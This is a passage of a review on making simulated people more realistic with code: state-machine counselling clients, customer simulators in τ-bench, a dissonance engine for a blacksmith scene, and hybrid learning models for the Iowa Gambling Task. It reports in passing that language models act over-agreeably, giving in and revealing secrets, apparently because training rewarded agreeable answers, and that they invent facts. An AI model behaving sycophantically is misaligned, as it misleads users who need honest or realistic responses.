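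The other loss, which is harder to repair, is that agents have no habits, because each one makes a new random draw every week. Suppose two thirds of a group work in any given week. In reality, they may be mostly the same people each time. In the simulation, everyone works about two weeks in three, and only 20% work four weeks running. The weekly totals can therefore be exactly right even when hardly any agent's history is plausible. Chopra and colleagues recommend archetypes for policies aimed at broad demographic groups, and individual queries for small populations in which the intervention depends on the person.

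## Simulated clients driven by a state machine

Counselling depends on the individual client, so probabilities shared by a whole group are of little use in simulating it. A trainee counsellor needs to practise with a client whose attitude follows from what happened earlier in the session. Several research groups have tried to simulate such a client by tracking the client's state of mind in code, and some have compared the result with models that had the same description of the client but no states.

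### Clients who give in too soon

*Motivational interviewing* is a style of counselling for people who might want to drink less, stop smoking or change some other habit. The counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for changing rather than arguing for the change. Many clients are ambivalent and some deny that they have a problem, so a trainee who meets only willing clients never practises the difficult part of the counselling.

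Trainee counsellors often practise by role-playing with each other. For *Patient-Ψ*, Wang, Milani and colleagues (2024) interviewed twelve mental health experts and trainees, who found such role-play unrealistic. All the experts said that their training had not prepared them for real patients. A language model is a cheap alternative, but when prompted with only a persona, it tends to reveal the client's secrets without being asked, accept the counsellor's view and resolve the client's problem within a session, probably partly because its training rewarded agreeable answers.

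Wang and colleagues tried to fix this with a more detailed description. Two clinical psychologists wrote 106 "cognitive models", each a structured account of a patient's history, core beliefs, coping strategies and typical thoughts. The prompt gave GPT-4 one of these and one of six conversational styles, such as "reserved" or "pleasing". Twenty practitioners compared these simulated patients with a baseline, GPT-4 given only a general description of a patient with depression or anxiety. On a scale from −2 to 2, they judged the detailed patients more realistic by 1.3 points on average. One said that a session with the baseline felt "almost like doing therapy with a therapist". Two language models that also rated realism reversed the experts' ranking, a reason for caution about any study graded by a model.

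The practitioners also disagreed about how to improve the simulated clients. One wanted them to use more explicit emotion words so that their scripted feelings came across. Another, who worked with prisoners, objected that prisoners tend not to use such words. Making a client's scripted feelings more obvious can therefore make it less like the person it represents.

A style written in advance also stays the same throughout the conversation. *PatientAct* (2026) points out that a client with a "resistant" style resists an empathic therapist as much as a dismissive one. A state machine can make the client's attitude depend on what the therapist does.

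### Four states and the ways out of them

Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2025) built clients of this kind in *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling*. Each client's profile lists a problem behaviour, personal background, a motivation that could lead the client to change, beliefs that hinder change, and any plans the client would accept. It also sets the client's *receptivity*, or openness to the counsellor, on a scale from 1 to 5. One profile describes Nick, who drank beer in a park with a friend and narrowly avoided trouble with a police officer. He believes that drinking once or twice is no problem and that his friends do it too. His motivation to change is that alcohol could hurt his soccer, and his profile lists no plan he would accept.

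The states come from a psychological theory of how people change their habits.

| State | The client's attitude | Permitted actions | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precontemplation | sees no need to change | Inform, Engage, Deny, Blame, Downplay | the counsellor brings up the client's own motivation |
| Contemplation | sees the need but hesitates | Inform, Engage, Hesitate, Doubt, Acknowledge | the counsellor has dealt with the beliefs that stand in the way |
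| Preparation | is ready to plan | Inform, Engage, Reject, Accept, Plan | the two have discussed a plan the client prefers |
| Termination | wants to stop for today | Terminate | none |

"Engage" covers polite moves such as greeting, thanking or asking a question. Whenever the counsellor has spoken, the simulator goes through four steps:

1. It updates the state. In Precontemplation, for example, a language model estimates how far the counsellor's words mention the client's motivation, as a percentage.
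2. It draws one action from those the state permits.
3. If the action needs facts, as Inform, Blame and Hesitate do, the model picks one item from the profile. Deny, Engage and Accept need none.
4. The model writes the client's line from a prompt that includes the state, the action and the chosen item.

The script therefore fixes the order of the states and the actions available in each, while a model judges whether the conditions for moving on have been met. If the model misjudges one remark, the client can end up in the wrong state, with the wrong actions available for the rest of the session.

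Clients can only move forward through the states. Yang and colleagues found no relapses in their recorded sessions, so they had no data on how often clients should relapse. However, they demonstrated a variant in which the client moves back one state with a probability of 0.3 per turn.

### How the client picks an action

The second step combines two sets of probabilities. The language model reads the conversation and says how likely each action is. Recorded sessions show how often clients in the same state and with the same receptivity took each action. The simulator averages the two and keeps only the permitted actions. For a permitted action *a*,

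*P*(*a*) = ½ [*P*<sub>model</sub>(*a* | conversation) + *P*<sub>recorded</sub>(*a* | state, receptivity)] / *Z*,

where *Z* is the sum of the averages over all permitted actions. Suppose that a client is in Precontemplation, which bars Accept, and that only three actions are in play:

| | Deny | Engage | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Recorded sessions | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
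| Average | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| After barring Accept | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0 |

The last row comes from dividing 0.3 and 0.5 by their sum, 0.8. The simulator draws a whole action at once, so the ratio between Deny and Engage stays the same, whereas a mask applied token by token would not preserve it. The published prompts list only the permitted actions anyway, so the final step should rarely remove much.

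In this example the script makes the next action harder to predict. If the model chose alone, with Accept barred, it would engage 86% of the time and deny 14%, an entropy of 0.59 bits. The averaged rule raises the entropy to 0.95 bits. It also brings the client closer to the recorded clients, who would deny 56% of the time, though it still gives the agreeable model half the weight. The script does make the larger course of the session predictable, since a client in Precontemplation may deny or engage but won't agree to a plan.

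### The comparison with unscripted clients

Yang and colleagues took their recorded sessions from AnnoMI, a collection of transcribed counselling videos. They selected 86 clients, had GPT-4 extract each one's profile, and simulated every client three times with each of five methods, which makes 258 sessions per method. GPT-3.5 played the client, the counsellor and a moderator who decided when to stop. Four of the methods served as comparisons:

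- the problem only, such as "drinking";
- an example, in which the model read the recorded session and played the same client with a different counsellor;
- the profile;
- the profile plus a list of all the actions with their descriptions, from which the model could choose freely.

With only the profile, Nick volunteered in his fourth line that he could lose a soccer scholarship because of his drinking. In his fifth he decided to quit, a plan that is not in his profile. With the state machine, he boasted about getting away with the beers, denied that he had a problem and said that drinking helped him fit in. He began to reconsider only when the counsellor asked whether drinking affected his training. Even then he hesitated, and he ended the session by asking for time to think.

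GPT-4 extracted a profile from every simulated session and checked it against the original. The first four columns give the percentage of sessions that matched. The last column gives the rank correlation between the receptivity of the simulated and recorded clients.

| Method | Background | Motivation | Beliefs | Plans | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 9.01 | 16.17 | 12.15 | 9.30 | −0.31 |
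| Example | 53.68 | 45.73 | 45.55 | 33.53 | 0.25 |
| Profile | 61.97 | 53.44 | 67.17 | 54.67 | 0.31 |
| Profile and action list | 67.09 | 55.33 | 68.60 | 57.17 | 0.33 |
| State machine | 70.57 | 73.37 | 71.70 | 68.51 | 0.58 |

A second set of measures compared how the sessions unfolded. The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the simulated clients use each action as often as the recorded clients and grows as those frequencies differ more.

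| Method | Average receptivity | Motivated by turn 20 | Average turns until motivated | Divergence of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 4.42 | 100% | 6.60 | 0.39 |
| Example | 4.08 | 100% | 7.60 | 0.24 |
| Profile | 4.12 | 96% | 9.76 | 0.15 |
| Profile and action list | 3.86 | 94% | 9.93 | 0.13 |
| State machine | 3.32 | 69% | 18.60 | 0.06 |
| Recorded sessions | 3.27 | 48% | 27.56 | 0 |

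The most informative comparison is with the client that had the profile and the action list. It had the same profile as the scripted client and could also deny or downplay its problem, yet it stopped resisting in about half as many turns. Telling a model that it may resist is evidently not enough. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the state machine, because the scripted client also had action frequencies from recorded sessions and a separate step for choosing facts. An ablation that removed these three components one at a time would show how much each contributed.

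The advantage was not limited to GPT-3.5. With each of six models, all now old, the state machine scored 15 to 18 points higher on motivation than the profile and action list. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model using the state machine even beat the much stronger GPT-4o without it on motivation (67.90 against 63.43) and receptivity (0.50 against 0.35), though not on background, beliefs or plans.

Experts also rated sessions for six clients, on a scale from 1 to 5.

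| Method | Background | Beliefs | Motivation | Plans | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | 2.61 | 2.00 | 2.61 | 1.56 | 2.38 |
| Profile and action list | 2.65 | 2.22 | 2.78 | 1.56 | 2.50 |
| State machine | 3.33 | 2.89 | 3.00 | 2.27 | 3.16 |
| Recorded sessions | 4.72 | 4.67 | 4.56 | 4.61 | 4.72 |

The script closed about 30% of the gap in realism between the profile-and-list client and the recorded client. The experts mainly complained that the unscripted clients gave in too easily.

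The clearest result is that the scripted clients were easier to control. Yang and colleagues set the receptivity of four clients to 1, 3 and 5 in turn, and experts rated the receptivity they saw. The scripted clients averaged 1.3, 3.0 and 4.3. Clients given only the profile and action list averaged 5.0, 4.3 and 5.0, so the setting had no useful effect on them.

### How far to trust the scores

Some of these measures test for behaviour that the script enforces. A scripted client cannot leave Precontemplation until the counsellor mentions the motivation in the profile, so a client who is persuaded to change should nearly always be persuaded by the listed reason. The script's lead over the profile-and-list client was largest where such conditions apply, at 18 points on motivation and 11 on plans, compared with about 3 each on background and beliefs. The action frequencies also came from the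 86 sessions that were used as the reference for the divergence. The low divergence shows that the code reproduced its data, but it is little evidence of how well the code would match clients in new sessions.

GPT-4's labels are another source of error. Two people reviewed them and judged 87% of the states, 85% of the actions and 80% of the receptivity scores correct. True accuracy may be lower, because the reviewers were checking existing labels rather than writing their own. Labelling errors affect all five methods, so they probably can't explain an 18-point lead, but they could explain a 3-point lead.

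The expert ratings avoid both problems, but the four experts were co-authors of the paper. The recorded clients were also played by actors, because AnnoMI consists of demonstration videos. The simulator may therefore have learned how actors show resistance to a counsellor who is about to succeed. Even so, the difference in receptivity between the two methods was so large that the result is hard to dismiss.

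The script also makes the client less adaptable. A counsellor might persuade a real Nick that his mother's trust matters more than a few beers, but the simulated Nick has one motivation, soccer, and no other argument can move him out of Precontemplation. Yang and colleagues suspect that this is why their most receptive clients scored only 4.3, and report that many sessions ended early because the simulated counsellor gave up. *PatientAct* raises the related objection that a single state or receptivity score applies to every topic, whereas a real client may talk freely about sleeping badly and avoid mentioning childhood.

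Other researchers model the client's resistance differently. PUPPET, as summarised in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), uses rules written by experts to move a client between mental states. Some designs replace named states with a formula that selects the client's stance. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) derives resistance from the client's beliefs, which particular remarks by the counsellor can activate. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) trains a model on conversations with resistant clients instead of using a script.

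### Evoke-Sim and the control of secrets

One failure that Yang and colleagues published shows a gap in their design. The simulator had sampled the action Deny, which calls for no facts from the profile, but the client, Nick, added that he played soccer and that a few beers didn't affect it. He could reveal this because the prompt that generates his lines contains the entire profile. The counsellor missed the hint and ended the session.

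Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, close this gap by withholding the facts from the model itself. Their simulator, Evoke-Sim, plays smokers using 83 profiles from conversations between real smokers and a counselling chatbot. The prompt at first contains only the client's general background. Motivations, barriers to quitting and possible next steps are added later, if the counsellor earns them.

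The session has three stages. In the first, the counsellor has to draw out at least one motivation and one barrier, and the client leaves if that takes more than ten turns. In the second, code keeps a score over the client's last ten turns, adding one for each statement in favour of change and subtracting one for each against. Six statements for and three against give a score of 3, which is enough to reach the third stage. The aim of the third stage is for the client to commit to a next step. The client ends the session if the score falls too low in the second or third stage. The limit is between −3 and −6, and is lower for smokers who began with more confidence and readiness to quit.

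At each turn, a fixed rule decides what the client may reveal:

1. If the counsellor confronts the client or pushes advice without permission, the client objects. In the first stage it also refuses to answer, and later it falls back on its barriers.
2. If the counsellor asks for three or more kinds of information at once, the client reveals nothing new.
3. If the counsellor asks about next steps or commitment before the third stage, the client refuses. After three such refusals it ends the conversation.
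4. Otherwise the code releases at most one new item of the kind the counsellor asked about. In the first two stages, this has to be a desire, ability, reason or need, and not a step towards action.

Language models classify what the counsellor and the client have said, and ordinary code handles everything else. Zhu and colleagues tested the design with three simulated counsellors, using GPT-5.2 in every role. One was deliberately confrontational. The second, MIBot, had a prompt based on motivational interviewing. The third, MI-Evoke, had the same prompt plus advice on strategy at every turn. Each counsellor met all 83 clients twice, once with the model seeing the whole profile from the start and once in Evoke-Sim. The table shows the share of clients who committed to a next step.

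| Counsellor | Whole profile visible | Evoke-Sim |
|---|---|---|
| Confrontational | 89% | 0% |
| MIBot | 94% | 23% |
| MI-Evoke | 100% | 99% |

The clients in the first column are so over-agreeable that nine in ten can be bullied into a commitment. A simulation like that is useless for telling good counsellors from bad ones. Evoke-Sim separates them, but partly because of how it was built. Its first rule directly penalises confrontation, and MI-Evoke's strategy module can read the simulator's stage and score, which no counsellor could do with a real client. The fairest evidence is MIBot's drop from 94% to 23%.

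The simulated client's rules encode the theory that people change when a counsellor draws out their own reasons and resist when pushed. Evoke-Sim can therefore test whether a counsellor follows motivational interviewing, but not whether the method works. Some real smokers may well respond to blunt advice, but the rules prevent simulated clients from doing so.

Evoke-Sim slowed disclosure as intended. With the two competent counsellors, clients who had the whole profile could disclose up to 20% of the sensitive items within the first few turns, far more than the real smokers did. Evoke-Sim had a smaller effect on invented facts. A language model judged that clients stated something absent from their visible profile in 55% of turns when the whole profile was visible and in 47% with Evoke-Sim, compared with 7% for the real smokers. The human figure is bound to be low, because the profiles came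 from those same smokers' conversations. Even so, a rate of 47% means that rules about which facts a client may use don't stop the model from making up others. *PsyInterviewee* (2026) states that in mental health interviews, the conversation may change how a simulated patient behaves and what it discloses but should not allow new clinical facts.

### Simulated customers in tests of AI agents

Developers who test customer-service agents need simulated people too. In τ-bench, a widely used test, one language model follows written instructions to play a customer, and the agent under test has to solve the customer's problem. If the simulated customer forgets its goal or invents an order number, even a good agent can fail.

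*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telephone-support setting in which a coded state machine tracks the customer's phone. The customer model has 30 tools for inspecting the phone or changing its settings. When the agent asks about the signal, the model calls a tool and reports the result, so it doesn't need to make up an answer. If it switches off airplane mode, the state machine updates the phone's state. The model still chooses its own wording.

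Two annotators read each conversation and marked the customer's errors, such as breaking its instructions or misusing a tool.

| Setting | Conversations with any error | With an error that made the task impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, instructions only | 47% | 13% |
| Retail, instructions only | 40% | 12% |
| Telephone support, tied to the phone's state | 16% | 6% |

Barres and colleagues attribute the improvement to the phone, which is plausible. But the three settings involve different tasks, and nobody ran the telephone customers without the phone's state or gave the airline customers an equivalent. The 6% is also only three conversations out of 50, so the difference from the six in retail could easily be chance. The drop in total errors, from 20 in 50 to 8 in 50, is more convincing.

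A simulated customer can follow its instructions without error and still not behave like a human customer. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores simulated users on how well they follow their instructions, and states that it does not measure human realism. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated users behaved more uniformly, gave more information at the start and pushed back less when something went wrong.

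These differences can distort the test results. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in τ-bench's retail tasks. Compared with these human customers, the simulated ones made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. They were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Tying a simulated customer to the state of a phone would not correct this, because the phone's state determines what the customer can truthfully report but doesn't affect the customer's patience or dialect.

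## Numerical engines that choose how the agent reacts

A numerical engine uses a formula to recalculate a character's attitude after every message, whereas a simulated client in a state machine keeps the same attitude until the counsellor meets a condition for changing it. *Deterministic Narrative Gravity* (Colmenero-Fernández and Ortega Alvarado, 2026) describes an engine built for a scene in a hillfort in north-west Iberia in the first century BC. A young warrior, Artai, comes to collect his sword from Enko, the blacksmith who has repaired it, and each man speaks three times. The formula is ordinary code, but a language model supplies its numerical inputs and writes the character's replies.

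### One turn at the forge

In the session that the paper traces step by step, Artai owes Enko ten coins but has three, because he spent the rest on dice and mead. He plans to claim that he saved the forge from outlaws. Before either man speaks, the model reads each character's private memories and produces an *anchor* and a *self-weight*, which stay fixed for the whole scene. The anchor states what the character expects and how he means to get his way. The self-weight, between 0 and 1, measures how far he puts his own aims ahead of the other man's. Enko has a self-weight of 0.7, and his anchor is to collect all ten coins because his roof has collapsed and his daughter is ill.

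Whenever the other character has spoken, the system goes through five steps:

1. The model classifies the message sentence by sentence. Demands, threats and arguments that endanger the anchor count as pressure, and information that the anchor did not anticipate counts as novelty. The model gives each item an impact score from 0 to 1.
2. Python code combines the scores into one number, the *effective dissonance*.
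3. Fixed thresholds on that number select one of four modes of reaction.
4. The code switches on up to three "inner voices", and the model writes a short passage for each.
5. The model turns the mode into an instruction. A last call writes the character's line from the instruction, the voices and a running note on what the other man seems to want and fear.

The second step starts from the average impact of the pressure items, *p*, and the self-weight, *s*. Together they give the base dissonance:

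*D* = min(1, *p* × (0.5 + 0.5*s*)).

Two other factors can then reduce it to the effective dissonance:

*E* = *D* × (1 − 0.3δ) × *h*.

The doubt δ grows with the impact of new information, but only if the model accepts that information, based on whether the character could check the claim, whether it fits what he knows and whether it changes his real situation. The habituation factor *h* starts at 1 and falls by 0.12 for each consecutive turn the character spends in the same mode, to a minimum of 0.5.

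| Effective dissonance | Mode | Average pressure that puts Enko there, without doubt or habituation |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.25 | Assimilation | up to 0.29 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | Negotiation | 0.29 to 0.59 |
| 0.50 to 0.65 | Opposition | 0.59 to 0.76 |
| above 0.65 | Reinforcement | above 0.76 |

The names come from mathematical models of how opinions spread. In those models, reinforcement happens when a message agrees with what the hearer already believes. But in this engine, reinforcement is the reaction to the strongest pressure, so it presumably means that the agent holds its position more firmly.

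Artai hands over his three coins and tells the story about the outlaws. The model scores the short payment as pressure of 0.75, which gives Enko a base dissonance of 0.75 × (0.5 + 0.35) = 0.6375. The paper reports an effective dissonance of 0.404, which selects Negotiation, but the inputs in the published trace don't produce that number. This is Enko's first turn, so habituation should not reduce the dissonance, and even a doubt of 1 would only lower it to 0.6375 × 0.7 = 0.446. With only the listed pressure and self-weight, it stays at 0.6375, and Enko should oppose Artai rather than bargain with him.

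A second, mild input that isn't listed would explain the result. The engine averages the pressure scores, so adding an item with an impact of 0.20 would lower the mean to 0.475 and the effective dissonance to 0.404. If so, the result shows an odd feature of the formula, which is that a customer who adds a small request to a harsh demand makes the smith more accommodating.

In Negotiation mode, Enko is told he may negotiate, "but NOT for free", and must ask for something tangible in return. Two of his three voices are active. The "shadow", which supplies selfish and suspicious thoughts, warns that the rescue may have been a trick, and a memory shows him his apprentice on the ground after a beam fell. The third voice, "emotion", which describes bodily reactions such as boiling blood, is inactive. The paper gives a threshold for each voice but not the formulas for the quantities that have to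 pass it. Enko tells Artai to help repair the roof: "I don't want coins, I want hands." Artai tries to get away with promising to pay later, but by the sixth turn he has agreed to work on the roof from dawn to dusk.

Some of Enko's behaviour follows from the formula alone, whatever the model writes, so a designer can derive limits that couldn't be derived from a written description of a stubborn smith. With a self-weight of 0.7, Enko can't stay in Reinforcement for a third consecutive turn, because even maximum pressure gives only 0.85 × 0.76 = 0.646. A character with a self-weight of 0 never exceeds a dissonance of 0.5, so he never opposes anyone.

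Within those limits, Enko's reaction depends heavily on the model's scores. A pressure of 0.75 puts him in Opposition and 0.77 puts him in Reinforcement, and probably no model can judge the severity of a remark that finely. Colmenero-Fernández and Ortega Alvarado write that the scores enter the engine with "no risk of hallucination", but a bad score can still produce the wrong reaction even when Python does the arithmetic correctly.

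### Forty-two scenes

Colmenero-Fernández and Ortega Alvarado ran the scene with seven configurations of Google's open Gemma models, which range from 4 to 31 billion parameters, and at three levels of friction. Artai has all the money at the lowest level, some of it at the middle level, and none at the highest, where his survival depends on the sword. They ran each combination once with the script and once without it, for 42 sessions in total. The unscripted characters received the same scenario and private memories as the scripted ones.

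The main measure was how the scene ended. An ending was "open" if the characters had agreed on a concrete commitment beyond the sixth turn, such as a day's work on the roof. It was "closed" if they had completed the deal, one of them had given in, or the talks had failed with nothing to follow.

| Models | Open endings with the script | Open endings without it |
|---|---|---|
| Three official models, 12 billion parameters or more | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
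| Two large models, heavily compressed by outside developers | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Two small models | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| All | 12 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

The script changed the ending in 12 of the 21 pairs, always from closed to open. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, all 12 would have gone in that direction about once in 4,000 tries, so the script almost certainly had an effect. It is much less clear how well the result would carry over to other scenes, because every session used the same two men and the same sword, and each combination ran only once. Repeating the sessions would add no information, since the system runs at temperature zero so that researchers can reproduce its results exactly. Rewording the prompts or changing the characters would provide useful variation, but nobody tried either.

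With the official 12- and 26-billion-parameter models, the script also raised the score for how well the characters adapted their offers when bargaining, by 1.55 points on a five-point scale. With these models, the scripted characters spent 67% of their turns in Negotiation mode.

#### What went wrong in small models

The small models performed worse with the script. Their characters spent between 53% and 80% of their turns in Reinforcement, and in two sessions they got stuck repeating phrases such as "Enough! Enough!" In another, Enko received the full ten coins, kept the sword anyway and demanded bone arrowheads and jars of honey. Colmenero-Fernández and Ortega Alvarado attribute this to the long scripted prompts, which contain more material than a small model can use at once.

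The mode counts suggest that the script may have gone wrong at the classification step, before the models wrote any dialogue. The Python code is the same for every model, so a difference in modes has to come from the numbers that the models put into it. The small models must have scored ordinary haggling as severe pressure. But one of the compressed models, with 31 billion parameters, spent 86.7% of its turns in Assimilation, so it must have scored almost everything as mild or given its characters little self-weight. A designer could check this easily by having a large model do the scoring and a small one write the lines.

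Small models also made strange mistakes without the script. In one scene, Enko mistook the chief's daughter for his own. The paper cites this scene as an example of a small model collapsing under dissonance, although its records list the session as unscripted.

*Sentipolis* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a related system, had the same trouble with a small model. It gives 25 characters in a Smallville-style town a persistent mood, stored as three numbers between −1 and 1 for pleasure, arousal and dominance. Conversations and reflection change the numbers, which then decay towards zero with a half-life of two hours. For example, if an insult lowers pleasure to −0.8 and nothing else happens, pleasure will be at −0.4 two hours later. The code uses human ratings to match the numbers to an emotion label, and the model expands the label into a paragraph for the character's prompt.

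Three language models judged how believable the characters were. Giving characters a stored mood raised believability by 35% to 85% with GPT-5.2, depending on the judge, but lowered it by 7% to 26% with the much smaller GPT-4o-mini. Fu and colleagues suspect that small models treat a description of a mood as an instruction to act it out.

### Rival explanations for the open endings

Colmenero-Fernández and Ortega Alvarado attribute the closed endings to *narrative gravity*, an agent's "probabilistic tendency to converge toward a dominant semantic configuration". This means that characters drift towards the most expected version of a scene. The term includes repetitive language, imitation of the other speaker and a readiness to give in, which they trace to the training that makes models agreeable. The inner voices are meant to counter this by putting unfriendly thoughts into the prompt.

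The measure of endings is a weak test of this account. A scene counts as closed if a character surrenders, if he refuses outright, or if the two men complete a fair sale, and an outright refusal doesn't suggest agreeableness. The 21 closed endings therefore show that unscripted characters finished their business within six turns, but not that anyone gave in too easily.

A simpler explanation for the open endings is the instruction that comes with Negotiation mode. The character must ask for something concrete in return, and a warrior without money has little to offer except future work or goods. A promise of either counts as an open ending. This explanation also fits the differences between models. All three official models reached open endings every time, and two of them spent most of their turns in Negotiation. The small models never reached an open ending and were mostly in Reinforcement,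 where they would not have received this instruction. An easy test would be to add that one sentence to the unscripted prompt. If the scenes then stayed open, the dissonance formula and the voices would be unnecessary for this result.

The published comparison can't settle the matter, because the unscripted version removes the anchor, the scores, the modes, the voices and the instructions all at once. Fu and colleagues removed the parts of their system one at a time, and one of their tests bears on a claim about the forge. Colmenero-Fernández and Ortega Alvarado say they convert numbers into voices because a model would treat a bare number such as "Dissonance = 0.71" as decorative text, but they didn't test this. When Fu and colleagues replaced the descriptive paragraph in the prompt with the raw mood numbers, emotional continuity fell by 1.94 points on a ten-point scale. It fell by about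 as much (1.72) when they cut the mood off from memory and dialogue altogether, so the model apparently made little use of the numbers to maintain emotional continuity.

Replacing the descriptive paragraph with raw numbers, however, raised believability by 0.67 points and emotional appropriateness by 1.61 points. The paper's table and text disagree about the sign of these differences, and the figures here follow the text. The test used one model for the characters and one as judge, so it gives only modest support to the idea that a character needs its feelings in words.

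Colmenero-Fernández and Ortega Alvarado themselves also classified the endings. They hid the labels for model and condition and initially agreed on 95.2% of the sessions. This agreement makes careless coding unlikely, but people who wrote a script can probably recognise its effects in a dialogue without seeing a label.

It is also unclear whether an open ending is more realistic. At the lowest level of friction, Artai has the money, and a customer who can pay usually pays and leaves. With the script, all three official models turned even this errand into a lasting arrangement. There are no human dialogues for comparison, so nobody knows how often such a scene should end with a commitment. Having pairs of people improvise it would be an easy way to find out.

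The unscripted agents were completely predictable on this measure because all their scenes closed. With the script, the three official models' scenes also all ended the same way, but with a different outcome. People haggling over a sword would surely produce a mix of the two outcomes.

The script controls a character's stance but leaves him free to invent facts. In the traced session, Artai says that the outlaws were Atuatuci looking for the iron of the Silures. The paper presents this as "anachronism-free", and both peoples did exist in roughly that period. But the Atuatuci lived in what is now Belgium and the Silures in Wales, both far from the forge in north-west Iberia. Colmenero-Fernández and Ortega Alvarado say that such inventions are not historical evidence and that archaeologists should check them.

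### Dissonance compared with experiments on people

The word "dissonance" comes from the psychologist Leon Festinger, who used it in 1957 for the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. The engine at the forge instead measures how hard the other man is pressing, adjusted for stubbornness. If Enko lied to a customer and felt bad about it, he would have dissonance in Festinger's sense, but the engine would register none unless the customer pressed him.

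Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, stayed closer to the original theory and compared their agents with the participants in the original experiments. Their script has no formula for dissonance. At each step, the model (Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters) summarises the character's situation, lists three attitudes and three beliefs, and looks for a contradiction among them. If it finds a serious one, it proposes three ways to resolve it, picks the most plausible and stores the resulting thought in the character's memory.

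In a 1959 experiment, participants turned pegs on a board for a long time and then told the next participant that the task had been enjoyable. Those who received $1 for the lie later rated the task higher than those who received $20. Festinger argued that $20 is reason enough to lie, but people who lie for $1 have to persuade themselves that they more or less meant it. Matyas and colleagues raised the payments to $5 and $200 and ran 50 simulations per condition. The table gives average enjoyment on a scale from −5 to 5.

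| Condition | Original participants | Agent with Festinger's steps | Agent without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small payment | 1.35 | 0.92 | 1.15 |
| Large payment | −0.05 | 0.09 | 1.33 |
| No payment, no request to lie | −0.45 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

The scripted agent reproduced the difference between the small-payment and large-payment conditions, but the unscripted one did not. In another experiment, participants were told they would have to eat a dead earthworm, had to wait, and could then choose to measure it instead. In the original study, 80% still ate the worm, compared with 60% of the scripted agents and none of the unscripted ones. When participants had the choice from the start, none in the original study ate the worm, but 22% of the scripted agents did.

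Matyas and colleagues got these matches by repeatedly adjusting the scenes by hand until the scripted agents showed the known effects. At first, many agents treated the pegs as a meditation exercise rather than a boring task, so the researchers inserted a memory of finding the task "tedious and somewhat boring". They also inserted memories that $5 was very little and that $200 was generous. When agents objected to helping corporations in an experiment on consumer goods, the researchers added a memory of having no ethical concerns. They even wrote into the prompt for resolving contradictions that people usually rationalise what they have already done, which is close to the theory's conclusion.

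Matyas and colleagues acknowledge this and present the results as showing that the theory's steps are sufficient to produce the effect. That seems right, since the unscripted agents went through the same adjusted scenes without showing the effect. However, the agreement with human data is weak evidence of predictive ability, because the researchers knew the human results while tuning. A better test would be an experiment whose result nobody knew until the agents had finished.

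### Attaching a language model to a fitted learning model

A researcher can also estimate an engine's settings from recorded human choices instead of adjusting them by hand. Psychologists have done this for decades with the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws 100 cards from four decks without knowing what they contain. Nedaei Janbesaraei, Hadian Rasanan and colleagues (2024), in *Do Human Reinforcement Learning Models Account for Key Experimental Choice Patterns*, give the original payoffs:

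| | Deck A | Deck B | Deck C | Deck D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain per card | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Losses in ten cards | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Total lost in ten cards | 1,250 | 1,250 | 250 | 250 |
| Net result of ten cards | −250 | −250 | +250 | +250 |

Decks A and B look attractive but lose money in the long run. Many people take a while to notice, and people with addictions often keep preferring them.

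A free language model plays this game too well. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 120 people, using reworded instructions and changed payoffs so that the models could not simply recall the published task. All five scored higher than the people did. In the last ten rounds, people divided their choices about equally between the two good decks, C and D, while each model clearly favoured one of them. Li and colleagues also fitted a learning model to the choices and found that every language model picked the deck with the highest learned value more consistently than people did. All five models are now old, but a better model would probably play even less like a person.

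Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BioLLMAgent*, therefore let a conventional learning model do most of the choosing. After each card, it updates the expected value *EV* of the deck:

new *EV* = *EV* + *A* × (*X* − *EV*),

where *X* is the amount won or lost. The learning rate *A* has one value for gains and another for losses. Suppose a player's rate for gains is 0.3, and the first card from deck B wins 100. The deck's expected value rises from 0 to 30. The next card brings the big loss, for a net result of −1,150. With a rate of 0.1 for losses, the expected value falls to 30 + 0.1 × (−1,180) = −88, and the player becomes wary of the deck. With a rate of 0.02 it falls only to about 6, so deck B still looks slightly profitable. The difference between a cautious and a reckless player is then a number that a researcher can estimate and inspect.

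The learning model, which psychologists call Outcome-Representation Learning, also tracks how often each deck wins and how recently the player chose it. It adds the three quantities, with weights fitted to the player, into a utility *U* for each deck. The language model contributes a second set of utilities. It goes through the whole task once in some role, giving a probability for each deck at every trial, and the code averages these into one fixed preference Π. The combined utility is

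*U*<sub>combined</sub> = (1 − ω)*U* + ωΠ,

with the weight ω set to 0.25. A deck's chance of selection grows exponentially with its combined utility. The language model thus works in the opposite way from the one at the forge. It doesn't react to events as they happen, and it writes no dialogue. It supplies a constant bias, much like advice that a player received beforehand.

#### How well it matches people

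Zuo and colleagues used six sets of recorded games with 350 participants, including 81 former users of amphetamine or heroin. With GPT-4o as the language model, they report an average correlation of 0.969 between the combined agent and the learning model on its own. This figure does not measure agreement with human behaviour, but it shows that adding the language model hardly changed the predictions.

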